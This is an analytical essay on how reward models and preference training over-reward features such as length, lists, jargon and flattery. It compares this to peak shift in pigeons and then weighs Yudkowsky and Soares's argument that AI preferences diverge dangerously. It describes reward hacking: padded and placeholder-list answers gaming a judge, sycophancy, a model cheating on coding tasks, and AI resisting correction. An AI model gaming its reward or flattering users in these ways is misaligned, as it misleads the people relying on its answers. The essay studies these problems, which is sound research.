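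Scores from real reward models do seem to depart from a straight line. Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, then plotted score against length for other answers from the same collection. In that collection, the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. The score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Beyond that it was much flatter, and in some cases it fell slightly. The test answers came from the same source as the training answers, so the plot doesn't show what happens at unfamiliar lengths. It also averages over different answers, and some of the long ones may have scored poorly for reasons other than length. Still, extending the slope for short answers would have overestimated the scores of long ones, even within the range of the data.

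### How the training compares with a pigeon's

Length is a graded feature, like wavelength, and is easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several others, including the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-type markers, and the share of an answer's words that also occur in the question. Flattery and vagueness have no unit of measurement, so an experimenter can make an answer more flattering but can't easily tell whether two changes were equally large.

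Negative examples also tend to be close to the positive ones, because both answers in a pair reply to the same question and often come from the same language model. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if a small difference reliably decides the winner, the score changes steeply with that difference. If 110-word answers beat 100-word answers 60% of the time, the score would have to rise 0.405 points for every ten extra words instead of every hundred. This is loosely like Hanson's result, in which a closer S− moved the peak further. But people probably have weaker preferences between answers of nearly the same length, which would make the slope less steep.

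The two kinds of training differ most in what counts as S+. Hanson's birds got grain at 550 nanometres and never at their S−. In the first length example, a 200-word answer beats a 100-word one and loses to a 300-word one, so it is the S+ in one pair and the S− in another. Only the preference for longer answers stays the same. People who learn a direction, such as "the bluer, the better", often produce open-ended gradients. A reward model can produce one without forming a rule, because adding up the gaps between scores has the same effect.

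The error-correcting rule in Blough's model moves the response to S+ towards a fixed value, whereas the Bradley–Terry rule sets only the gaps between scores. The highest score can therefore fall outside the range of training lengths unless longer answers have also lost comparisons. If they have, as in the second training set, the highest score can fall between training lengths, and there is no peak shift.

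### Tests that change one feature

In a controlled test, a researcher changes one feature of an answer, keeps the rest the same as far as possible, and compares the scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each so that it contained more of that feature. They then had the result rewritten without the extra feature, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged the pairs, as did people, who cast three votes per pair.

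Reward models favoured the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People mostly preferred the structured versions too. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs on jargon and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% doesn't necessarily mean that the models exaggerate the human preference. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 points. If two answers differed only in structure, a model that had learned exactly this difference would score the structured one higher every time. The test counts how often one version scores higher, so it can't show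 how large the gap is or whether even more structure would widen it.

Each feature also increased by only one step, which probably kept it within the range of the training data in most cases. In one illustration, a 10-word sentence about exercise becomes a 41-word one, and the chatbot answers used to train reward models will include many of both lengths. The jargon example, in which exercise promotes "hemodynamic homeostasis", is odder and might lie beyond most training answers, but there is no agreed scale of jargon to check this against. A preference for more of a feature within the training range could be a bias the model learned directly, so it isn't evidence of peak shift.

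*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer, which averaged 184 words, and a correct one, which averaged 171. A language model also padded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. If length made no difference, a reward model would rank the correct answer above the wrong one as often with the padding as without it.

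All five models failed this test. The oldest, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the unpadded answers but usually ranked the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models instead made more mistakes when the correct answer was padded. An answer of 477 words is ordinary for a chatbot but long for a school maths problem, so the training data may have contained many answers of that length but few to such problems. The test used only two lengths for each correct answer, so it couldn't have found a peak.

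The results also show why a correlation between length and score is weak evidence that a model rewards length itself. On RewardBench 2, a standard set of test answers, Fein and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. The correlation was still positive, at 0.27, for one of the newer models that penalized padding. Longer answers may score higher because they contain more useful material, even if padding lowers the score. The same doubt applies to the strong correlation reported in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), which plots score against length for 4,000 answers from a language model.

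Fein and colleagues also varied how certain an answer sounded. When they put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored wrong answers stated plainly above hedged ones. This bias is strong, but it favours plain assertion, which is surely common in the training data. They also tested sycophancy by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to questions whose answers the models had otherwise ranked correctly. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The suggestion was either present or absent, so this test did not measure responses along a gradient.

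Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied which features a reward model learns from its training data. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark 19 features as present or absent in answers from the Anthropic collection, which contains 160,800 pairs. They estimated how much each feature added to the score, both for a model trained on that collection and for an earlier version that wasn't. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the earlier version and raised it by 2.09 in the later one, while the amount eloquence added fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later version still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs.

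These estimates describe answers from the model's own training set, so none of the answers fall outside its range. Revel and colleagues went slightly further by rewriting answers in a more positive tone, which made wrong rankings more likely. But they intended these changes to be mild, and testing a feature only as present or absent can't show whether the score would keep rising.

### Changing which answers lose

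The length example suggests that training a reward model on rejected answers with an exaggerated feature should weaken its preference for exaggeration. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a similar idea. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. In discrimination training terms, they put an S− among the exaggerated answers.

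On average, the gap between how often the models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by a few points for structure and sycophancy, where the models had not favoured the feature more than people did. The experiment supports the idea that the choice of losing answers controls the bias, but each rewritten answer had already lost once, so the models may have learned partly from its other faults.

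The newer models' lower scores for padded answers may have a similar cause. Fein and colleagues point out that developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. If this made the rejected answers longer than the preferred ones, scores could fall with length instead of rising, just as swapping the rewarded and unrewarded noise reversed the slope in rats. But the old and new models also differ in size and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

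*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a more controlled change, in which researchers retrained a reward model with less weight on pairs whose winner was longer and more weight on pairs whose loser was longer. Accuracy rose on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, another set of test answers. *RRM* (2024) describes expanding the training set. On average, the preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones in the original set but shorter in the expanded set.

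Training a reward model to ignore length can also do harm, because people sometimes want a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers weakened the link between length and score. It also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on questions where people preferred the longer answer. How long is too long depends on the question, so a reward model would need to learn many peaks.

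Fein and colleagues found a clue to how length affects the score. They averaged the last hidden layer's activity separately for padded and unpadded answers, and took the difference between the averages as a direction for length. When they removed each answer's activity along this direction, the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

A reward model's last step is typically a weighted sum, so the score changes linearly along any direction in that layer. The score need not change linearly with the number of words, because a 2,000-word answer may lie no further along the direction that represents length than a 500-word one. Transformers also usually normalize the activity just before the last step, which puts some limit on the score.

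### One-word answers

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested much stranger answers. Ten reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including fragments of computer code, emoji, blank spaces and control tokens. Hardly any of these can have appeared as an answer to such a question in training, so this test did go beyond the training data.

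Of the two models that Christian and colleagues discuss most closely, one gave its highest scores to familiar words such as "love" and "wonder", and the other to "freedom" and "love". The second model gave many of its lowest scores to pieces of code, which scored about −11 compared with an average of −6.8. These results are evidence against a general preference for the unfamiliar. They have less bearing on peak shift, because a piece of code is not an exaggerated version of a good answer.

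The words do vary along one graded feature, how positive they are. Christian and colleagues used published ratings from −5 to +5 and found that more positive words scored higher. In eight of the ten models, the score rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones, so there was no general sign of levelling off. When they asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. But these were ordinary English words, and the rating scale ends at +5, so the test can't show how a reward model would score something more positive than any familiar word.

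Capital letters provide a rough check on whether exaggeration raises scores, and the results are mixed. In the second model, scores rose from "love" (2.28) to "Love" (2.67) to "LOVE" (3.25), but "freedom" scored slightly higher than "Freedom". In the first model, "Wonder" scored higher than both "wonder" and "WONDER". Each spelling is a separate token, so the models can't measure emphasis directly and have only the connections they learned between tokens.

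Some of those connections come from earlier training. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already been trained on a vast amount of text. Christian and colleagues found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, in some cases even after they allowed for how positive the words were. They suspect that this preference comes from the earlier training, which would favour familiar words. Because of that training, an answer such as a 2,000-word text can also be outside a reward model's comparisons without being new to the network. As with the networks that simulated frogs, two reward models trained on the same comparisons might respond differently to new answers because of what they had learned before.

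### A test with longer answers

None of these experiments varies a graded feature step by step beyond its range in the training data. Such a test would be fairly simple for length. A researcher could train a reward model only on pairs of answers between 100 and 400 words, chosen so that the longer one usually wins, and then score answers of 500, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 words. A second model would learn from pairs in which the longer answer wins half the time, and a third from pairs in which it usually loses.

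The longer test answers should come in two versions, one with more useful material and one with padding, because higher scores for better answers would be expected. If the first model's score for padded answers peaked at 500 words and the second model's did not, the result would resemble Hanson's. If the first model's score were still rising at 3,200 words, the gradient would be open-ended over the tested range. The third model should favour answers shorter than 100 words if the direction of the preference carries over, although an answer can become too short to address the question.

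## What happens when a system is optimized against a reward model

A reward model that scores 2,000-word answers too highly does little harm while every answer it receives is about 250 words long. The error starts to matter once a system optimized against the model produces 2,000-word answers because they score well.

The simplest way for developers to set up such a search is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a question, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the ideal result of this training. If λ is the weight of the penalty, then

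new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score/λ)

The earlier reward model's score rises by 0.405 points for every extra 100 words. If the starting model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 250 words and a standard deviation of 60, the formula moves the whole curve towards longer answers.

| Penalty weight λ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length after training (words) | 265 | 396 | 542 | 980 |

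The reward model is the same in every column. Under a strong penalty, its mild preference for longer answers has hardly any effect. Under a weak one, the average answer has more than 800 words, although the longest answer in the training pairs had 400. Best-of-n sampling lengthens answers less. If length alone decided the score, the highest-scoring answer would average about 356 words when chosen from 16 answers and about 505 when chosen from 60,000.

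### Gold and proxy scores

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how such a search affects the quality of the answers. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels. The search used only a smaller model's score, called the proxy reward.

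As the search went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. They measured how far the language model had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the answers it now gives. With d as the square root of that divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward R:

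best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it fades. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

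Larger proxy models had a smaller β and reached a higher gold reward. More training comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from the search, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score two points higher on the proxy then score, on average, one point higher on the gold reward, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

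Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the extremal version, the search produces answers unlike those in the training data, and for these answers the proxy no longer tracks the gold reward. In their example, longer answers were always better in training, so the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, although extra length eventually stops helping.

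This account describes something like an open-ended gradient in an animal, but the experiment didn't test it. Gao and colleagues mention seeing overlong answers in other work but did not report which features of the answers changed as the gold reward fell. Their curves show how much quality was lost, but several kinds of error could produce the same curves.

Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This proxy still ranks answers perfectly, so using it to choose the best of n answers can't make the results worse. The same paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward may rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Still, researchers have found the rise and fall in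 image generators as well as language models, according to *CriticHack* (2026).

### A recent case with written criteria

Many developers now replace the trained reward model with a general language model that checks each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion weights this way on medical questions. GPT-4o mini judged the answers during training, so its score was the proxy. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to 1,000 other medical questions with their own rubrics. The stronger judge's score was the gold score.

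The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gap had grown from 29 to as much as 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

The stronger judge also makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would move its whole curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. A bias that grew as the answers changed could, and they concede that the two curves alone can't rule this out.

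Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" on almost any question. In the science run, every late answer also reached the maximum length. This looks like an open-ended preference for length, but longer answers may simply have had more chances to satisfy a lenient judge. The limit may also have lowered the gold score directly by cutting answers off.

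The parallel with discrimination training is weaker here than for an ordinary reward model. GPT-4o mini applied written criteria, and nobody had trained it for this task on pairs of better and worse answers, so its preferences had no obvious S− to shift away from.

### Training on comparisons directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the language model's own probabilities as a score:

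score = λ × ln(new probability/starting probability)

Training puts this score into the Bradley–Terry rule and adjusts the language model until the preferred answers tend to score higher, so the search is part of the training. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, which again requires a score gap of 0.405, and the starting model gives both equally often. The trained model then has to give A 2.25 times as often as B if λ is 0.5, and about 58 times as often if λ is 0.1.

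Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for this kind of amplification in answer length. The preferred answers were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in Anthropic's collection of conversations (79.6 against 75.7) and 8% longer in a collection of summaries (37.9 against 35.2). After DPO, the models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data.

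Park and colleagues describe these lengths as significantly outside the training distribution. This is true of the distribution as a whole, but not every answer was necessarily longer than any in training. Doubling the average conversational answer adds about 80 to its length, and the standard deviation of the preferred answers was 74, so many training answers must have been that long. A summary of twice the average length is about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so more of the summaries would have been unusually long.

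Park and colleagues also tested whether the score depended on an answer's length. Length had little or no effect on the score among answers from the training data, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variation among answers that the trained models wrote. They take this as evidence of a length bias that appears only outside the training data.

However, the method could produce this correlation without any learned preference for length. The score sums a contribution from every token, and a model writing its own answer tends to choose tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the starting model did, so each extra token raises the score on average. The doubling of length is better evidence of amplification than the correlation is.

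Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the familiar rise and fall in quality with DPO and two related methods. They trained models of three sizes to summarize posts and used GPT-4's judgement of the summaries as the gold standard. With a weak penalty, quality often peaked after a quarter of the training data.

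They also show how probability can move to an answer that is in no training pair. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and a starting model that gives A and B equally often. The data contain two comparisons, and A wins one while B wins the other. DPO fits the data perfectly whenever A and B remain equally likely. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fit, but so do 5%, 5% and 90%, because the data include no comparisons with C.

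In a simulation, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of moves. All three training methods made both sequences less likely, including the preferred one, and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. This shift toward unfamiliar sequences needn't resemble peak shift, because the sequences that gained probability could be any others, whereas Hanson's pigeons preferred a light in a particular direction from S+.

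### Three reasons for a falling gold score

The gold score may fall because the language model exaggerates a feature that people prefer only within limits. The search may also find answers that score well through some accident of the reward model's training, or the reward model may have been wrong from the start, even about ordinary answers. Only exaggeration resembles peak shift, because the favoured answer then lies further along a dimension that separated the better answers from the worse.

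A wrong proxy can do harm even when all the answers are familiar. Suppose people would accept answer A 90% of the time and answer B 60% of the time, but B has a confident tone that the reward model overvalues. The reward model scores A at 0.45 and B at 0.80. The starting model gives each answer half the time, for an average acceptance of 75%. Reinforcement learning lowers this to 72% with λ at 1, and to 61% with λ at 0.1. The gold score falls from the first step, although both answers were common before training.

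In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) come closest to separating the three causes, because they compared the trained models' answers with the human comparisons and trained many reward models on the same data. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and those that copied more from the original text. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled both the summaries' length and the longest sequence they shared with the original, which looks like exaggeration of a learned preference.

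The frequency of lists is harder to explain. In a set of helpful conversations, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list. After reinforcement learning, the share was about 50% for three of five reward models, and for the five combined. People showed no detectable preference for lists in the comparisons, so this may be an arbitrary error, and the differences between the five reward models suggest that chance played a part. But lists may also be correlated with something people did prefer, such as clear organization.

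In another task, the reward model checked only whether a summary agreed with its source. Training made the summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, presumably because a text with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The reward was incomplete from the start because it gave no credit for being informative.

A striking habit in the final answers is therefore not enough to identify the cause. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to score answers containing apologies highly. This could be exaggeration if the preferred answers in training apologized slightly more often than the rejected ones; otherwise, it was an arbitrary error.

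The other experiments provide less evidence about the cause. Gao and colleagues' labels always agreed with the gold reward, so mistaken labels can't explain their result, but their experiment can't distinguish exaggeration from arbitrary errors. Park and colleagues show that a mild preference for length grew, but not how much of the loss in quality it caused. The simulation by Rafailov and colleagues isolates movement to arbitrary answers, but in a task far simpler than writing.

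### Remedies as tests of the cause

Each explanation predicts that different remedies should work.

| Cause of the fall | Combining reward models with different random starts | Correcting for one feature, such as length | Adding comparisons that include extreme answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Little help, because all learn the same trend | Helps, if it is the right feature | Helps |
| Arbitrary errors | Helps, because their errors differ | Little help | Helps until the search finds other errors |
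| Proxy wrong from the start | Little help | Helps only if that feature is the mistake | Little help if people repeat the mistake |

The table omits penalties for moving away from the starting model because they should limit the damage whatever the cause. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the language model had moved. The penalty worked like stopping the training earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

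In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five proxy reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They either used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted an amount that grew with the disagreement among them. The gold reward no longer fell in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers. In reinforcement learning, preventing the fall also required a small penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, it required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

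These results suggest that errors peculiar to one reward model caused most of the fall in that experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues got a less favourable result with human comparisons. Combining five reward models helped, especially when each started from a separately pretrained language model, but it did not always prevent the fall. Length, copying and the use of lists kept increasing because all or most of the five models rewarded them.

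The two studies may differ because they defined quality differently. Coste and colleagues' proxies learned from the gold model's own labels. If the gold model overvalued long answers, the proxies would learn to do the same, and the experiment would count those answers as good. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar problem when a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models showed less decline than an independent language model did. Experiments with an artificial gold model may therefore miss part of the exaggeration that people would object to.

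Correcting for length tests whether exaggerating it makes answers worse. Park and colleagues subtracted an amount proportional to length from the reward in DPO's objective. At the same average length, the corrected models beat the uncorrected ones by up to about 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries, as scored by GPT-4. GPT-4's tendency to score long answers higher can't explain this difference, because the average lengths were equal. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another correction shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance. Exaggerated length was evidently part of the problem in these models.

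Length was only part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues applied Park's length correction to a summarizing model with 2.8 billion weights, and quality still rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point. They suspect that the correction made the decline worse. The remaining decline could come from other exaggerated features or from arbitrary errors, and correcting for length doesn't show which.

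As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tested rubric dropout, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is missing. Leaving out about half the criteria reduced the drop in the science run from 21.5 to 16.4 points, so about three quarters of the drop remained. This partial success is consistent with either cause, because dropout weakens any habit that depends on a few criteria, whether the habit exaggerates something useful or exploits a mistake by the judge.

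The closest equivalent to changing an animal's S− is to add comparisons in which the extreme answer loses to the reward model's training data. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, adding such pairs reduced reward models' preference for several exaggerated features. Developers can collect similar pairs during optimization by periodically asking people to compare the language model's latest answers. People can then reject answers that have become too long, for example, and developers can train a new reward model on the results.

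Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate that splitting a search of total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two would therefore add as much as going from eight to sixteen. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing gains.

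New comparisons should correct both exaggeration and any arbitrary errors that the search has exposed. To tell these apart, a researcher could add pairs in which the overlong answer always loses and repeat the search. If the gold score stopped falling, exaggerated length would be the likely cause. If it fell as before while the answers stayed short, something else would be the cause. People, or a judge not used in training, would have to make the final judgement, because a gold model that also prefers longer answers would not show the improvement.

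## The argument from superstimuli to AI preferences

When a reward model overrates long answers, its developers can notice and retrain it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, worry about a far more capable AI that acts on its own preferences and that nobody can correct. They base part of their case on a comparison with junk food.

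### From candy bars to AI

The comparison goes back to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*. He writes that a candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human taste evolved, so it matches people's taste buds more strongly than any natural food. He calls it "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset". Despite this vocabulary, the essay is about competition between companies and draws no conclusion about AI. Yudkowsky argues that a company that makes its video game 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers, so companies have a reason to keep making their games more addictive even after players come to harm.

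Yudkowsky and Soares apply the comparison to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. One part of the supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, argues that natural selection gave people a liking for sweetness because that was easier than giving them a concept of nutrition. Sweetness was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make sweet food that was bad for them. Similarly, a chatbot trained on users' approval may acquire a drive to flatter people instead of a wish to help them, because flattery also earns approval.

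The book's other example is sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an AI with more control over its surroundings than it had in training might satisfy some strange preference with something "as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar".

The argument is that training determines a learner's preferences only among the options it encountered during training. The option it would like best may be one it never encountered, and a capable enough learner will find or make that option. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the result would almost certainly be disastrous for people.

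Neither the 2007 essay nor the supplement's pages on how training shapes an AI's preferences mention peak shift. It could still support the claim that a learner's favourite option lies outside its training, but only if the examples resemble peak shift.

### Exaggeration and substitution

The candy bar looks more like an intensity effect than peak shift. More sugar stimulates the taste receptors more strongly, and animals' responses on intensity dimensions often keep rising beyond S+. Peak shift would also require an S−, and the essay doesn't name one. Bland or bitter food might serve as the S−, but a liking for sugar could rise with concentration without one, just as a bird's preference for an outsized egg might not depend on one.

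The essay also overstates how extreme a candy bar is. Honey is about 80% sugar and rendered animal fat is nearly all fat, while a typical chocolate bar is roughly half sugar and less than a third fat. People's ancestors could have eaten sugar or fat in higher concentrations, but not in that combination. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares mentions honeycomb as a natural food that might have given an early hint of the human sweet tooth.

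The book's ice cream example doesn't fit simple exaggeration either. The blog post *And it was surprisingly good* explains that aliens who knew how human taste evolved might expect people to love bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt. People mass-produce ice cream instead, which has much less sugar and fat. If liking rose with the concentration of both, people should prefer the bear fat. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show that preferences are hard to predict. It is also some evidence against the different claim that preferences favor the most extreme stimuli.

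The post's author bought a jar of bear fat and served it this way to other bloggers. Of the six who filled in a survey, three rated ice cream higher, two rated the bear fat higher and one rated them equally. Both foods averaged 8.5 out of 10. People who volunteer to eat bear fat are a biased sample, as the author admits, and Yudkowsky suspected some of his followers of wanting to prove him wrong. But bears are much harder to farm than cows, so what shops sell is a poor guide to what people would like best.

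Sucralose separates sweetness from calories, which usually came together in the foods people evolved with. It activates the sweetness receptor, but a drink made with it need not taste any sweeter than one made with sugar, so it involves no exaggeration.

Suppose a learner scores food by a weighted sum of its sweetness and calories. It trains only on ordinary sugary food, which has one unit of each, and has to give that food a score of 1. The two weights must then add up to 1, but training doesn't determine either weight separately.

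| Weight on sweetness | Weight on calories | Ordinary sugary food | Twice as sugary | Sucralose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All three learners score the sugarier food twice as high, so their preference for exaggeration doesn't depend on how training divided the weights, though their response to sucralose does. The error-correcting rule in Blough's model of the pigeon would produce the middle row if both weights started at zero, because sweetness and calories are equally active on every trial.

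Even the learner that cares only about sweetness likes sucralose no more than sugar. It would need another motive to prefer sucralose, such as wanting to lose weight, which is why many people choose diet drinks. Sucralose is therefore a good example of how training can leave a preference undetermined, but it gives no reason to expect the preference to peak beyond the training examples.

### A favourite outside the data by any route

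Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this. Their argument requires only that the learner's favourite option lies outside its training data, whether through exaggeration, substitution, a new combination or an accident of training. Elsewhere in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might have come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but each could lead the AI to do something quite different once it had more options.

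This reply makes the limits of peak shift irrelevant, because the most preferred option no longer has to lie in a particular direction from S+. But it also means that evidence for peak shift does little to support the argument, which then depends on how many new options a capable system has and how strongly it prefers them.

Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 familiar options and a million unfamiliar ones, and its liking for each is an independent draw from the same bell curve. Its favourite will be unfamiliar 99.9% of the time. But unfamiliar options might appeal to it less on average, especially if its responses fade as inputs become less familiar. If their average is about 1.6 standard deviations lower, the favourite is equally likely to be familiar or unfamiliar. If it is three standard deviations lower, the favourite is nearly always familiar. Even with a billion unfamiliar options,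 the chances are equal when their average is only about 2.9 standard deviations lower. Real preferences aren't independent draws, but the example shows that a huge number of unfamiliar options doesn't by itself make the favourite likely to be one of them.

What an AI system most prefers can lie outside its training data without being harmful, as a new recipe or a chess move that nobody has played might. The argument holds only if what the system most prefers also conflicts with what people want. Soares expects this conflict because small differences between a system's preferences and people's can grow once the system has more power, as the difference between tasty and healthy food grew when people invented junk food.

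*Review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that organisms have "extremely normal preferences", since people like ice cream but not jet fuel. Jet fuel holds more than twice as much energy per kilogram as sugar, so people's tastes don't simply track energy. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people evolved to like certain tastes instead of energy itself, but it also suggests that the liking fades for things that don't resemble food, as pigeons' responses fade for colours far from those they were trained on.

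### Whether evolution is a good guide

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, attack the analogy most directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that natural selection can change only an organism's genes, which contain none of what it learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts every weight directly. They therefore compare it to learning within a lifetime, whose results are more predictable. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

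Peak shift is an effect of learning within a lifetime, so it tests this objection. Hanson's pigeons responded most to a wavelength only about 10 nanometres from the one he had rewarded, in the direction Spence's theory had predicted. That result is closer to the predictable learning that Barnett and colleagues describe than to a preference nobody could have foreseen.

Quintin Pope also argues, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that evolution could not penalize eating ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas AI developers can penalize bad behaviour when they see it. The experiments that added exaggerated answers to reward models' training pairs as the rejected answers give this some support, although the additions helped with some features much more than others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that correction has to work before an AI is powerful enough to resist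 it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs can resist correction in some circumstances but not others, which would leave time to fix problems.

The economist Robin Hanson (not the Hanson of the pigeon experiments) objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that the argument proves too much, because it would apply to any descendants changed by training or selection, including human ones. This is a fair objection to the general form of the argument, though human descendants would presumably start with brains much more like ours than an AI's network is.

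Barnett and colleagues also complain that the book offers almost no evidence from real AI systems. The supplement's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* does list six cases, including a version of ChatGPT that became extremely sycophantic after an update, a Claude model that cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that fed users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares see these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is rare and recognizably human.

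Sycophancy is the case that most resembles a superstimulus, because training often rewarded flattery and the chatbot then produced too much of it. But sycophancy is also a familiar human fault, and Barnett and colleagues themselves count it among the plausible risks of AI. It is some evidence that training can exaggerate a rewarded habit, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would pursue something unrecognizable.

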